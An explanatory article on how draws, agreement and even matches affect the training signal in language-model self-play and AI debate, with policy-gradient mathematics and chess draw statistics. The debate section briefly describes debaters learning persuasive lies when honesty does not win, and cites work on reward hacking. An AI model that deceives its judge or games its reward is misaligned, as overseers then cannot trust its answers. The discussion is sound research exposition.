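# Draws and agreement in AI debate and self-play: when evenly matched opponents stop giving a training signal

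## What are self-play and AI debate, and what counts as a tie?

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against a copy of itself. AI debate applies this idea to answering questions. Two AI debaters argue before a judge, whose verdict determines their rewards. Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries something, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high number. In a contest, the high numbers come from beating the opponent. When the two sides are equally good, neither may be able to beat the other, and it is not obvious whether training has succeeded or the system has only stopped learning from the contest.

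### Self-play

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to train language models of four to eight billion parameters on tic-tac-toe, a very small version of poker, and a bargaining game. In tic-tac-toe, a single model plays both sides. At each turn, the training program shows the model the board and tells it which player it is, and the model writes out some reasoning and then a move. The model receives a reward only when the game ends. The winning side gets +1 and the losing side −1, while both get 0 in a draw, when the board fills up without three in a row. The training program then makes each side's moves more or less likely depending on whether the result was better or worse than expected, and the updated model plays both sides in the next batch of games.

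Both players in self-play share one set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), so any improvement in the learner also improves its opponent. When one player is much stronger than the other, the result is almost the same whatever moves they make, so neither learns much about which moves are better. Self-play keeps the players evenly matched, so the opponent gets harder to beat as the learner improves. This is called an automatic curriculum. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against opponents that never change. Training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve the model at all. Training against a fixed language model helped until the learner had found weaknesses to exploit, and then progress stalled.

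*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play to include play against past versions of an agent as well as its newest copy. It lists Go, chess, poker and several video games among the areas where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

Tic-tac-toe is a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' rewards always add up to zero. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the self-play reward averaged over both seats is therefore zero in every game, however well or badly the model plays, so training cannot aim to raise that average. Instead, training treats each seat in turn as the learner and the other seat as part of the learner's environment.

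The natural resting point of such a contest is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In tic-tac-toe, a careful player can avoid losing whatever the opponent does. Two careful players are therefore at an equilibrium, since a player who tries something different can at best draw again and may lose. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal chances, because an opponent could exploit any predictable preference. The players still win and lose at this equilibrium, about equally often.

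### The debate proposal

Board games come with a referee, namely the rules. Most of the questions that people would like to put to a capable AI do not. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to put a human judge in the referee's place. The simplest version of their game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
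3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge sees the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so each debater learns to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge is the person or model that decides who won, and is often weaker than the debaters. It follows a plain-language instruction, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

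Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, only a single line of argument in which each side had every reason to give its best reply. The rules are harsher than in a friendly conversation. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she has conceded that Bob's answer beat hers, and she should lose.

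Irving and colleagues propose debate for tasks where an answer can have flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. They contrast these with tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling an image, which a model can learn by imitation, and tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well, such as a robot's backflip. In a debate, the opposing debater gains by pointing out a flaw. If the alleged flaw is itself hard to assess, the next statement can attack it in turn, down to a point simple enough for the judge to check. Similarly, a Go novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength, is good, but can let a second copy of AlphaZero answer it, watch the game to the end and count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement for general readers, compares the debaters to expert witnesses who argue before a jury. Its examples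 of hard-to-supervise work are an agent active in computer security and another that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium. If the claim is false for some kind of question or judge, the same training rewards skilled persuasion. They treat whether it holds as an empirical question to settle case by case. OpenAI likewise concedes that nothing guarantees optimal play or correct statements.

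The proposal's training curriculum comes from self-play in board games. Suppose that Alice and Bob both start by making random statements. Alice need only be slightly better than random to win. As each improves, the other has to improve to keep winning, so the difficulty rises without anyone having to prepare harder lessons. Using copies also serves a purpose in debate that it doesn't serve in Go. If Alice were a much stronger debater than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute, and the judge would have no protection against them. The designers of debate therefore want the debaters to be roughly matched, and giving both the same weights is an easy way to do this. Speaking order can still favour one side, but simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed would correct for that.

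Irving and colleagues were less sure that training would progress steadily. They imagined a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, so one of them goes back to lying and wins for a time. Training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles in games, but they knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play.

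In the 2018 proposal, debate is a method for training models rather than for getting better answers out of finished ones. The reason given is that alignment, making a system's behaviour accord with what people want, is difficult to add after the system has learned the wrong behaviour. Once training is over, the model can stop after step 2 and give its answer, since the arguments made during training have already shaped that answer. OpenAI describes debate as "a way to get a training signal for complex goals". A training signal is the information in the rewards about which behaviour to make more likely.

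In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model at Google DeepMind both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged each debate by voting eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. These rewards sum to one, whereas those in the original debate proposal sum to zero, but subtracting a half from each makes them sum to zero without changing the equilibria.

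"Debate" is also used more loosely for methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these methods from debate before a judge. Such discussions have no winner, and their usual purpose is to improve the answer to the question.

### Who chooses the sides

Under free choice, each debater picks its own answer. Irving and colleagues wanted this rule for debate in actual use, because it doesn't require any debater to fool the judge. Under assigned sides, the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, and usually at least one has to defend a false answer.

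They nevertheless assigned the sides in their own first experiment. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One player had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when six pixels were chosen at random. When the two opponents chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. Assigning sides makes a result like this easy to interpret, because if honesty beats every available lie, a debater trained to play optimally would choose honesty without being told to. The players chose pixels by searching through possible continuations and learned nothing between games, so the experiment tested the rules of debate but not self-play training.

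Later work mixes the two rules. Kenton and colleagues mention two earlier projects that trained debaters on questions with two possible answers and made them argue for the wrong answer half the time. In an intermediate format from 2024, one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it. In other experiments, a proposer offers an answer and a critic comments on it. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic may also agree, and both sides can win. These rules determine which kinds of tie are possible. For example, two debaters assigned opposite answers can never end up on the same side, even when one answer is clearly right.

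### Draw, agreement and parity

In ordinary speech, "a tie" can describe a single game, a pair of opinions or a season's results. The corresponding outcomes in training need separate names.

A *draw* is a contest that ends with no winner, so both sides receive a reward of zero. Tic-tac-toe between perfect players is the standard example. In a baseline test of 10,000 games in *A Technique to Create Weaker Abstract Board Game Agents via Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two players that always chose the best move drew every time. Against an opponent that moved at random, the same perfect player won 99.5% of its games when it went first and about 80% when it went second. The 2018 debate game has no draws, since the judge must name a winner. But with eight votes, a four-to-four split gives each debater half a point, which is effectively a draw.

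*Agreement* means that both sides give the same answer, such as Alice and Bob both saying Alaska, so they have nothing to contest in the answer itself. Agreement does not settle who wins. Under the 2018 rules, they would still make statements, and the judge would still have to pick a winner.

*Parity* means that each side wins about half of the decided contests in a long series, though every contest may have a clear winner. Liu and colleagues matched their self-play model against its own version from 16 training steps earlier. It won 52.3% of the games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. The same method raised one model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. A separate model trained against a fixed opponent went from winning none of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less. A model can therefore progress rapidly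 while winning only about half of its games against a recent copy. The same win rate can also occur with no progress, since two players who move at random and swap seats will also split their decided games evenly.

A draw or an agreement can mean that the contestants have found the truth, or only that they have stopped learning from the contest, and the problem is to tell which. Perfect players draw at tic-tac-toe because neither side can force a win, so a draw is the correct result and they have nothing further to learn. But draws also become common well before anyone has shown that the play is perfect. When Li and colleagues used language-model self-play on tic-tac-toe and the two other games from *SPIRAL*, the share of drawn games rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% over a training run. They regard the loss of the training signal as a real concern for a small, fixed set of games.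 In debate, two debaters who both say Alaska may have found the best destination. They may also be copies of one model with the same mistaken belief about Bali, in which case neither has any reason to raise the objection that the judge needs to hear.

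## When does an even match leave nothing to learn from?

Draws, agreement and parity affect training only through the rewards they produce, so whether a model learns anything from an even match depends on how the learning rule uses those rewards. Self-play systems for language models mostly use a policy gradient. A policy is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible move in each position. The policy gradient is the direction in which to adjust the model's weights so that its expected reward rises fastest. Where that gradient is zero, it gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

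### The policy gradient

Nobody can compute this gradient exactly for a language model, since that would mean playing out every possible game. Training programs estimate it from a batch of N games:

ĝ = (1/N) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − bᵢ) ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is everything that one player saw and did in game i, and Rᵢ is that player's reward, which is +1, 0 or −1. The term π(τᵢ) is the probability that the model makes the same moves in the same positions. The gradient ∇ is the list of rates at which a quantity changes with each weight, so ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction that most quickly makes those moves more likely. The baseline bᵢ is the reward expected beforehand, and the difference Rᵢ − bᵢ is the advantage. The estimate averages one term per game. A game with a positive advantage pushes the model towards the player's moves, one with a negative advantage pushes it away from them, and one with zero advantage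 adds nothing.

Suppose a player wins 70% of its games and loses the rest. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, its expected reward is 0.4, so a win has an advantage of 0.6 and a loss −1.4. If this player then draws, the advantage is −0.4, because it usually does better. For an opponent whose expected reward is −0.4, the same draw has an advantage of +0.4. A draw gives a player no training signal only when its expected reward was already zero.

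Subtracting a baseline does not change the gradient on average, as long as the baseline does not depend on the moves in the game it is used to score. The probabilities of all possible courses of play must add up to one, so they cannot all rise together, and equal pushes on every course of play cancel when weighted by how often each occurs. In symbols, the average of ∇ log π(τ) is zero, and so is any constant times it. A good baseline reduces the noise in the gradient estimate. Li and colleagues prove that, under a standard simplifying assumption, the noise is lowest when the baseline equals the true expected reward for that game and seat.

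### Two seats, two baselines

The two players' rewards in a zero-sum game always cancel, so their average is always zero and gives no gradient for training. The program therefore computes a separate gradient for each player while holding the other player's policy fixed. Better moves can then raise each player's own expected reward.

Each seat also needs its own baseline, because many games favour one seat. If the first player wins 70% of the time, a baseline shared by both seats would be zero. The first player's moves would then get an average push of +0.4 and the second player's −0.4, just because of their seats. These pushes cancel in the long run, but they add noise to each batch.

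Liu and colleagues deal with this in *SPIRAL* with a method they call role-conditioned advantage estimation. The program keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game, starting from zero. After every game, the new average is 95% of the old one plus 5% of the latest reward. Three games with two roles each need only six averages.

Liu and colleagues also ran the training without any baseline, which in a zero-sum game is nearly the same as sharing one between the seats. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it was giving only bare moves such as "bet". Its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. The size of the gradient fluctuated erratically and then dropped to nearly zero after step 200, whereas with role baselines it stayed near 0.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the model's degenerate play to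 the noise. Whatever the cause, the gradient vanished at a policy that was worse than the one before it.

A running average has to be up to date, however. Li and colleagues trained on a large collection of game variants, most of which came up only a few times in a run, and running averages for each role did badly. Scores usually peaked within the first 40 steps, and for the model whose progress was plotted, scores then stayed below their starting point for most of the run. Li and colleagues' own baseline combines the results of other plays of the same game in the current batch with a prediction based on the game's rules, its size and the player's seat. A four-billion-parameter model trained with this baseline averaged 64.9% across 13 reasoning benchmarks, compared with 62.7% with the running averages.

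### An even score gives the most varied rewards

Parity by itself is no threat to any of this. If a player wins with probability p and otherwise loses, its expected reward is 2p − 1. The square of the reward is always 1, so the variance, a measure of how much the rewards spread around their average, is

1 − (2p − 1)² = 4p(1 − p).

If a game has no draws and is scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the variance of the result is 4p(1 − p), where p is one player's chance of winning. The variance is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1, and falls to 0.36 at p = 0.9 and about 0.04 at p = 0.99. An even match therefore gives a learner the most variation in results to learn from, which is the usual argument for matching players closely.

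Draws reduce the spread of rewards. If a fraction d of games are drawn and the rest split evenly, the average reward is zero and the variance is 1 − d, the share of games with a winner. This agrees well with results from runs on the four-billion-parameter model, where roughly 5% to 8% of games were drawn. Li and colleagues estimated the variance within each game and seat in those runs at between 0.91 and 0.95.

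Low reward variance limits the size of the expected gradient. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a simple version of this limit for self-play in *Breaking the Impasse*. If the length of ∇ log π never exceeds a constant G, the length of the expected gradient is at most G times the standard deviation of the reward (the square root of its variance). At a draw rate of 98%, the standard deviation is 0.14, so this bound is a seventh of what it would be with no draws.

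*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proved a similar bound for a model that answers prompts, proportional to the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The bound holds whatever the expected reward, so a model that always earns the same poor reward gets as little guidance as one that always earns the best. Three of the seven text-generation datasets examined contained many prompts on which the model's rewards were low and barely varied, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, nor did making the model's choices more random. Briefly training the model to imitate good answers first worked better. For some datasets, imitation on 1% of the prompts was enough for the later reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it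 reached after imitation on all of them. These experiments had no opponents, but an opponent whose policy stays fixed during an update is just another part of the task, so the same difficulty applies to training against one.

A lack of variety affects many training programs even more directly, because they calculate their baseline from a small group of attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. The program calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

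How often that happens is easy to work out for eight independent games in which wins and losses are equally likely. All eight are draws with probability d⁸. All eight are wins with probability ((1 − d)/2)⁸, and the same goes for losses. The total is

d⁸ + 2((1 − d)/2)⁸.

| Draw rate | Variance of the reward | Chance that all eight games end alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.05% |
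| 80% | 0.20 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 43% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 85% |

A draw rate of 30%, about the highest that Li and colleagues recorded, wastes hardly any groups. It wastes fewer than if there were no draws, because eight games are less likely to all end the same way when there are three possible results instead of two. The number of wasted groups rises steeply only when the draw rate is between about 80% and 100%. Unequal players have the same problem. If one side wins 90% of the games and none are drawn, the chance that all eight end the same way is also 43%.

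Real groups don't fit this calculation exactly, because a game can favour one seat and a model can play the same way every time. Li and colleagues played each sampled game five times per step and found that between 4% and 13% of their groups had identical results. For five independent, balanced games, each with a 10% chance of a draw, the corresponding formula gives just under 4%. Lopsided games probably account for much of the excess.

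### One answer scored from both sides

Varied rewards can still produce no update if the program combines them badly. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) study matrix games, in which one player picks a row of a payoff table, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is what the row player wins from the column player. The model reads the table and writes one answer that proposes a strategy for each player. They prove that varied rewards can produce no update under a shortcut that scores every answer twice, as the row player's and as the column player's, and puts both scores into one GRPO group.

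The proof takes three steps:

1. If the answers earn r₁, r₂ and so on in the row role, they earn −r₁, −r₂ and so on in the column role. The average of the whole group is exactly zero.
2. Dividing by the group's standard deviation σ gives answer k two advantages, rₖ/σ and −rₖ/σ.
3. Both advantages multiply the same ∇ log π, because they belong to the same piece of text. Their sum is zero.

The advantages cancel exactly in every batch, however much the answers differ in quality. If one answer scores 0.9 and another 0.1, the program computes four nonzero advantages, but their combined update does not favor the better answer. Only an optional penalty that keeps the model near its starting point can still change the weights, and that penalty does not depend on the game.

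Nie and colleagues limit the theorem to that design, so it does not cover self-play between separate copies of a policy, or separate role groups that the program normalises differently. Separating the groups alone does not always solve the problem. If the same answer earns r in one group and −r in the other, and both groups use the same formula, its two advantages are still equal and opposite. *SPIRAL* avoids this because its two players write different moves at different turns, so the updates towards the winner's moves and away from the loser's apply to different text.

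For their own training, Nie and colleagues dropped the opposing scores and rewarded each answer for being close to an equilibrium. They trained on tables with two or three rows and columns and tested on tables with five. The success rate, counting the best of four attempts, rose from 2% to an average of 37% across three training runs, with individual runs ranging from 14% to 58%.

### Matching pennies

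Uniform rewards guarantee a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when rewards vary. This can happen in matching pennies, a two-choice relative of rock-paper-scissors. Each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, player 1 wins and gets +1 while player 2 gets −1. If they differ, the rewards are reversed, so no game is a draw.

Say that player 1 currently chooses heads half the time, and that a single weight controls this probability through the softmax function, which language models also use to turn scores into probabilities. For this weight, ∇ log π is +½ after heads and −½ after tails. The expected reward is zero, so the baseline is zero too. That leaves four possible outcomes for player 1:

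| Player 1 chooses | Result | Advantage | Push towards heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Win | +1 | +½ |
| Heads | Loss | −1 | −½ |
| Tails | Win | +1 | −½ |
| Tails | Loss | −1 | +½ |

If player 2 chooses heads 60% of the time, player 1's heads wins 60% of the time and tails 40%. Player 1 then wins with heads in 30% of games and loses with tails in another 30%, while the other two outcomes occur in 20% each. The average push is 0.1 towards heads, which is the better choice. If player 2 instead chooses each side half the time, all four outcomes are equally likely and the average push is zero.

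Player 1 wins exactly half of its games against either opponent, and its reward has a variance of 1 against both, so neither number can be used to tell whether player 1 has something to learn. The result depends on player 1's choices only against the biased opponent, so that is the only match it can learn from.

When both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, they are at the game's only equilibrium, and each player's expected gradient is zero. But a zero gradient for one player doesn't prove that it is playing its equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent who chooses evenly at random, always choosing heads also earns zero on average and produces no gradient, yet an attentive opponent would beat it every time. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability.

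The gradient can also be tiny when a player is doing very badly. Suppose player 1 chooses heads 99% of the time and player 2 chooses heads 1% of the time. Player 1 loses about 98% of its games, yet the average gradient towards tails is only 0.019, compared with 0.49 if player 1 chose evenly. Player 1 tries tails so rarely that it has almost no wins to learn from, as Razin and colleagues found in language models.

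The weights keep moving even at the equilibrium. Each game pushes them by a half in one direction or the other, and these pushes cancel only on average. In a batch of 1,000 games, the leftover push is typically about 0.016. As soon as chance moves player 1 slightly towards heads, player 2 has something to learn again and chooses tails more often. Player 1 then moves towards tails, player 2 moves towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

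In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), ordinary self-play made the two players' probabilities circle the equilibrium without settling on it. In *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020), a method in which each player followed only its own gradient moved away from the equilibrium at every step-size limit tested, while a method that accounted for the opponent's response converged. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) found that making one player learn faster stretches the paths along that player's axis but leaves the resting point where it was.

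One known fix is to average each player's policy over all of training. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) found that these averages reached equilibrium in every small game tested, but such an average is awkward to compute for a large neural network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything, such as chess, but may cycle in games where they do not. It may therefore cycle in matching pennies, since neither player sees the other's coin before choosing.

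### Why a nonzero advantage is not enough

A batch in which every advantage is zero produces no gradient, so learning requires at least one nonzero advantage. That is not sufficient, however, because in matching pennies at equilibrium every advantage is +1 or −1 and the resulting gradients average to zero.

Drawn games can have nonzero advantages and still teach the model nothing. The baseline that Li and colleagues use includes a prediction made before the batch, so it almost never equals the actual reward. Their logs showed no advantages of zero, even in groups where every game had ended alike. Suppose that a position is certain to be drawn whatever the player does, and that the baseline is 0.2. Each game then has an advantage of −0.2 and pushes the model away from the moves it happened to make. Over many games, these pushes fall on every move in proportion to how often the model makes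 it, so they cancel. Li and colleagues therefore use the draw rate and the share of groups with identical results to put an upper limit on how much of a batch can lack a signal, and do not count the absence of zero advantages as evidence of learning.

Neither figure shows why the results became uniform. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary baseline settles in the same way whether play has become as good as possible or the model is stuck. They trained a four-billion-parameter model by self-play on a resource-trading game. Its reward and the length of its games rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed outside model fell. Nearly all the self-play games were ending the same way. Separate baselines for the two roles could not help, because an accurate baseline equals the result that always occurs.

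The remedy applies when the average reward has stopped changing and nearly all games end the same way. The program then raises the baseline for the common result and lowers it for rare ones, so that games with rare results have more effect on training. In the trading game, a model trained this way won 32% of its games against three outside models, compared with 17% for a model trained with *SPIRAL*'s method.

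Because this baseline depends on how the game ended, and therefore on the moves, it changes the average gradient. In effect, it adds a bonus for rare results. That seems reasonable in a negotiation game with many untried strategies. But two perfect tic-tac-toe players also have steady, uniform results, and there the same rule would reduce the penalty for a losing blunder relative to a correct draw. The rule also needs a few unusual games to amplify. If every game ends alike, every game gets the same raised baseline and the updates cancel as before. In the trading game, the failure showed up only in play against the fixed outside opponent, since the self-play rewards had looked healthy throughout.

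## What happens when game-playing systems become strong enough to draw?

Uniform results can come from a model that has stopped improving or from very good play. In chess, the best-documented case of the latter, draws have become more common as players and programs have improved, although nobody has proved how a perfect game would end.

### Draws rise with thinking time

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on classical chess and on nine variants that each change one rule. Each of the ten networks then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. AlphaZero plays almost the same game every time under fixed conditions, so the program picked the first 20 moves (ten per side) partly at random, favouring moves that its search rated highly.

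Longer thinking produced more draws in all ten games. It also moved White's average score, which counts a draw as half a win, closer to 50%. The table gives this score for classical chess and four of the variants.

| Rules | End of training | One second per move | One minute per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 54.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Torpedo (pawns may always move two squares) | 57.0% | 56.8% | 54.0% |
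| No castling | 55.7% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 54.9% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Pawns may step back | 53.0% | 51.1% | 50.1% |

The training games included extra random moves to encourage exploration, so the first column differs from the other two in more than thinking time.

White's score depends on both the draw rate d and White's share w of the games that have a winner:

score − ½ = (1 − d)(w − ½).

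White can at most win every game that isn't drawn, so a score of 50.8% for White means that at least 1.6% of the one-minute classical games had a winner. For Torpedo the minimum is 8%. As the share of drawn games approaches 100%, White's score approaches 50%, even if White wins all the other games.

Among human players, by contrast, White's score rises with playing strength. In a large database of games up to 2003, players rated below 2100 drew 32.1% of their games against opponents of similar strength, and White scored 53.1%. Players rated 2700 or above drew 58.4%, and White scored 55.7%. White won 55% of the decisive games in the lower group and 64% in the higher one. That increase raised White's score by more than the extra draws pulled it toward 50%, whereas for AlphaZero the draws had the larger effect.

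Draw rates also depend on how the games are run. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) ran 17,400 self-play games with the chess program Stockfish set below full strength. The draw rates at three increasing strength settings were 1.1%, 12.8% and 16.2%. A smaller replication, using newly written software on a faster computer, found different draw rates at the same settings. Both studies stopped any game that reached 150 moves per side and scored it as a draw, so some draws may have come from players too weak to finish a game they were winning.

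### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to consider each move and may use chess programs, so their games are among the most accurate that people play. In championship finals and candidates' sections from 2010 to 2013, 82.3% of 1,512 games ended in a draw. By 2019, the draw rate in top-level correspondence play had reached 97%.

In the world championship finals alone, the draw rate rose less steadily. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, it climbed from 75% in the 25th final (2009–2013) to 93.4% in the 30th (2017–2019), then fell to 89% in the 31st and 87.5% in the 32nd, which ended in 2022. Most of the decisive games in the 32nd final were losses by one player, who lost 13 of 16 games. The other competitors played 120 games among themselves and drew at least 116 of them, or 96.7%.

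The 33rd World Championship final in correspondence chess ended in 2025 with ten joint champions. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses, finishing three points ahead of the field. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum discussion from November 2023, one commenter said they would not be surprised if the whole event had only one win, caused by a player miscopying the program's move.

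Draws have also become more common in over-the-board chess, though more slowly. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. It attributes the difference to skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes.

### When a draw is the right result

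Every game of this kind has a definite result under perfect play: a win for the first player, a win for the second, or a draw. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw. They first calculated the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the starting position until the lines of play reached positions whose results they already knew. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but they did not have to examine them all, because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one adequate reply to each move the opponent might make.

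Because perfect play in checkers has been proved to end in a draw, a draw between two checkers programs needs no further explanation. But it does not prove that either program plays perfectly, since each may have made mistakes that the other failed to exploit.

No one has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play, but most strong players believe it is. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in 1889 that all experts accepted this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the starting position may also be drawn in all nine variants, because draws became more common as thinking time increased. Results from correspondence play also suggest that chess is a draw, but the players rely on similar programs and may share those programs' weaknesses.

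Perfect play does not always lead to a draw. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win by starting in the centre column, so the first player would win every game between perfect players. With an accurate baseline for each seat, these results would provide no more training signal than an unbroken run of draws. In 2,030 games between copies of a weak Connect Four program, Flick and colleagues found that the first player won 22.5 percentage points more often after starting in the centre than after starting elsewhere.

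A high draw rate can also hide a large difference in strength. In 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, drawing 72 and winning 28.

### What a learner gains from a drawn game

AlphaZero learns from more than the final result. For each position, its neural network estimates how the game will end, as a number v between −1 and 1, and assigns each legal move a probability p. The program then searches ahead from the position, looking more often at promising moves, and plays the move that it has examined most. As *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, explains, training adjusts the network to predict both the moves chosen by the search and the result of the game. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

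(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the result of the game and π(a) is the share of the search spent on move a.

A draw affects the first term whenever the network's estimate v was not zero. If v was 0.3, the error is 0.09 and training lowers the estimate. If v was −0.3, training raises it. The second term does not depend on the result. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 60%, but the search finds that the move loses a rook and spends only 5% of its time there. Training then lowers the move's probability, even if neither side plays it and the game is drawn.

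Drawn games therefore remain useful for training AlphaZero as long as searching ahead improves on its initial choice of moves. The language models in *SPIRAL* learn only from the results of their games, so they depend more on those results varying.

Search only partly solves the problem, because to reject a losing move, the program has to recognise the resulting position as lost, and it learns to do this from games with a winner. If almost all training games are well-played draws, such positions become rare. Starting games from unusual positions is one way to supply more of them. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system that starts about half of its training games after a random opening of up to four moves per side and the other half from saved positions. It also trains more often on positions where the search result differed most from the network's initial output.

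### Imposed openings

Competitions between chess programs also don't rely on the normal starting position. The organisers choose a set of openings, often ones that favour one side, and the two programs play each opening twice, swapping colours.

On a scale where an extra pawn is worth 1.00, White starts the game with an advantage of about 0.20. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that a side needs an advantage of more than about 0.70 before a win becomes more likely than a draw with the best available play. In an opening near that threshold, a win and a draw are about equally likely, so a small difference in skill can decide the result.

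Playing each opening twice, with the programs swapping sides, keeps the contest fair. If both programs win with the favoured side, the pair of games is tied 1–1. If one program wins with the favoured side and draws with the weaker side, it wins the pair 1½–½. A program can now gain by converting an advantage or defending a bad position, which it may never need to do from the normal start.

The contest now measures how well a program handles the chosen positions, including some it would never enter on its own, rather than how well it plays chess from the beginning. The choice of positions matters, but small differences between openings are hard to measure. In simulations by Flick and colleagues with 290 games for each of ten openings, the opening with the best results was truly the best only about 44% of the time.

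### Changed rules and scoring

Changing the rules can reduce draws. In *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, four of the nine variants had fewer draws than classical chess at both one second and one minute per move: Torpedo, a milder version of Torpedo, chess without castling, and chess in which stalemate counts as a win. For each, the probability of a lower draw rate than classical chess was at least 99.9% at one second and 87% at one minute. But the stalemate rule reduced draws by only 2.4% at one second and 0.8% at one minute.

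The effect may be much larger when people first try a new variant. At the first tournament without castling, held in Chennai in 2020, 89% of the games had a winner. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who proposed the variant and worked on the AlphaZero study, expected more decisive games only until players developed new opening theory. Some of the drop in draws may therefore be due to unfamiliarity and could disappear with practice.

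Another approach keeps the moves and changes how many points the players receive. Kaufman tested this with the chess program Komodo at about the level of a human world championship match:

| Results scored ¾–¼ instead of ½–½ | Remaining draws |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6% |
| Stalemate | 63.4% |
| Stalemate, or leaving the opponent with only a king | 55.9% |
| Both of these, and threefold repetition | 22.6% |

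The last rule gives only a quarter of a point to the player who repeats the position for the third time, even if the opponent forced the repetition. It removes most draws, but it also penalizes successful defence. A program trained under this rule would learn to avoid repetitions that are good moves in ordinary chess.

These scores still add up to one point per game, so the contest is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Football scoring gives three points for a win and one for a draw, so the total depends on the result and the contest is no longer zero-sum. Two players who draw every game earn one point each per game, while two who take turns losing on purpose average one and a half. Kaufman also objects that this scoring penalizes Black for achieving a good result. White's advantage is too small to force a win, so awarding more points for wins does not make them easier to achieve against sound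 play.

### New games

Li and colleagues' GameSmith trains language models on a large collection of games so that they don't exhaust a few familiar ones. GPT-5 wrote the new games within three fixed templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading resources. It could write rules such as what counts as a winning line, but the code that assigned rewards and hid private information stayed the same. Of the 80 games it proposed, 26 entered the collection. Changing the rules, sizes and notation of these games and three from *SPIRAL* gave 336 variants.

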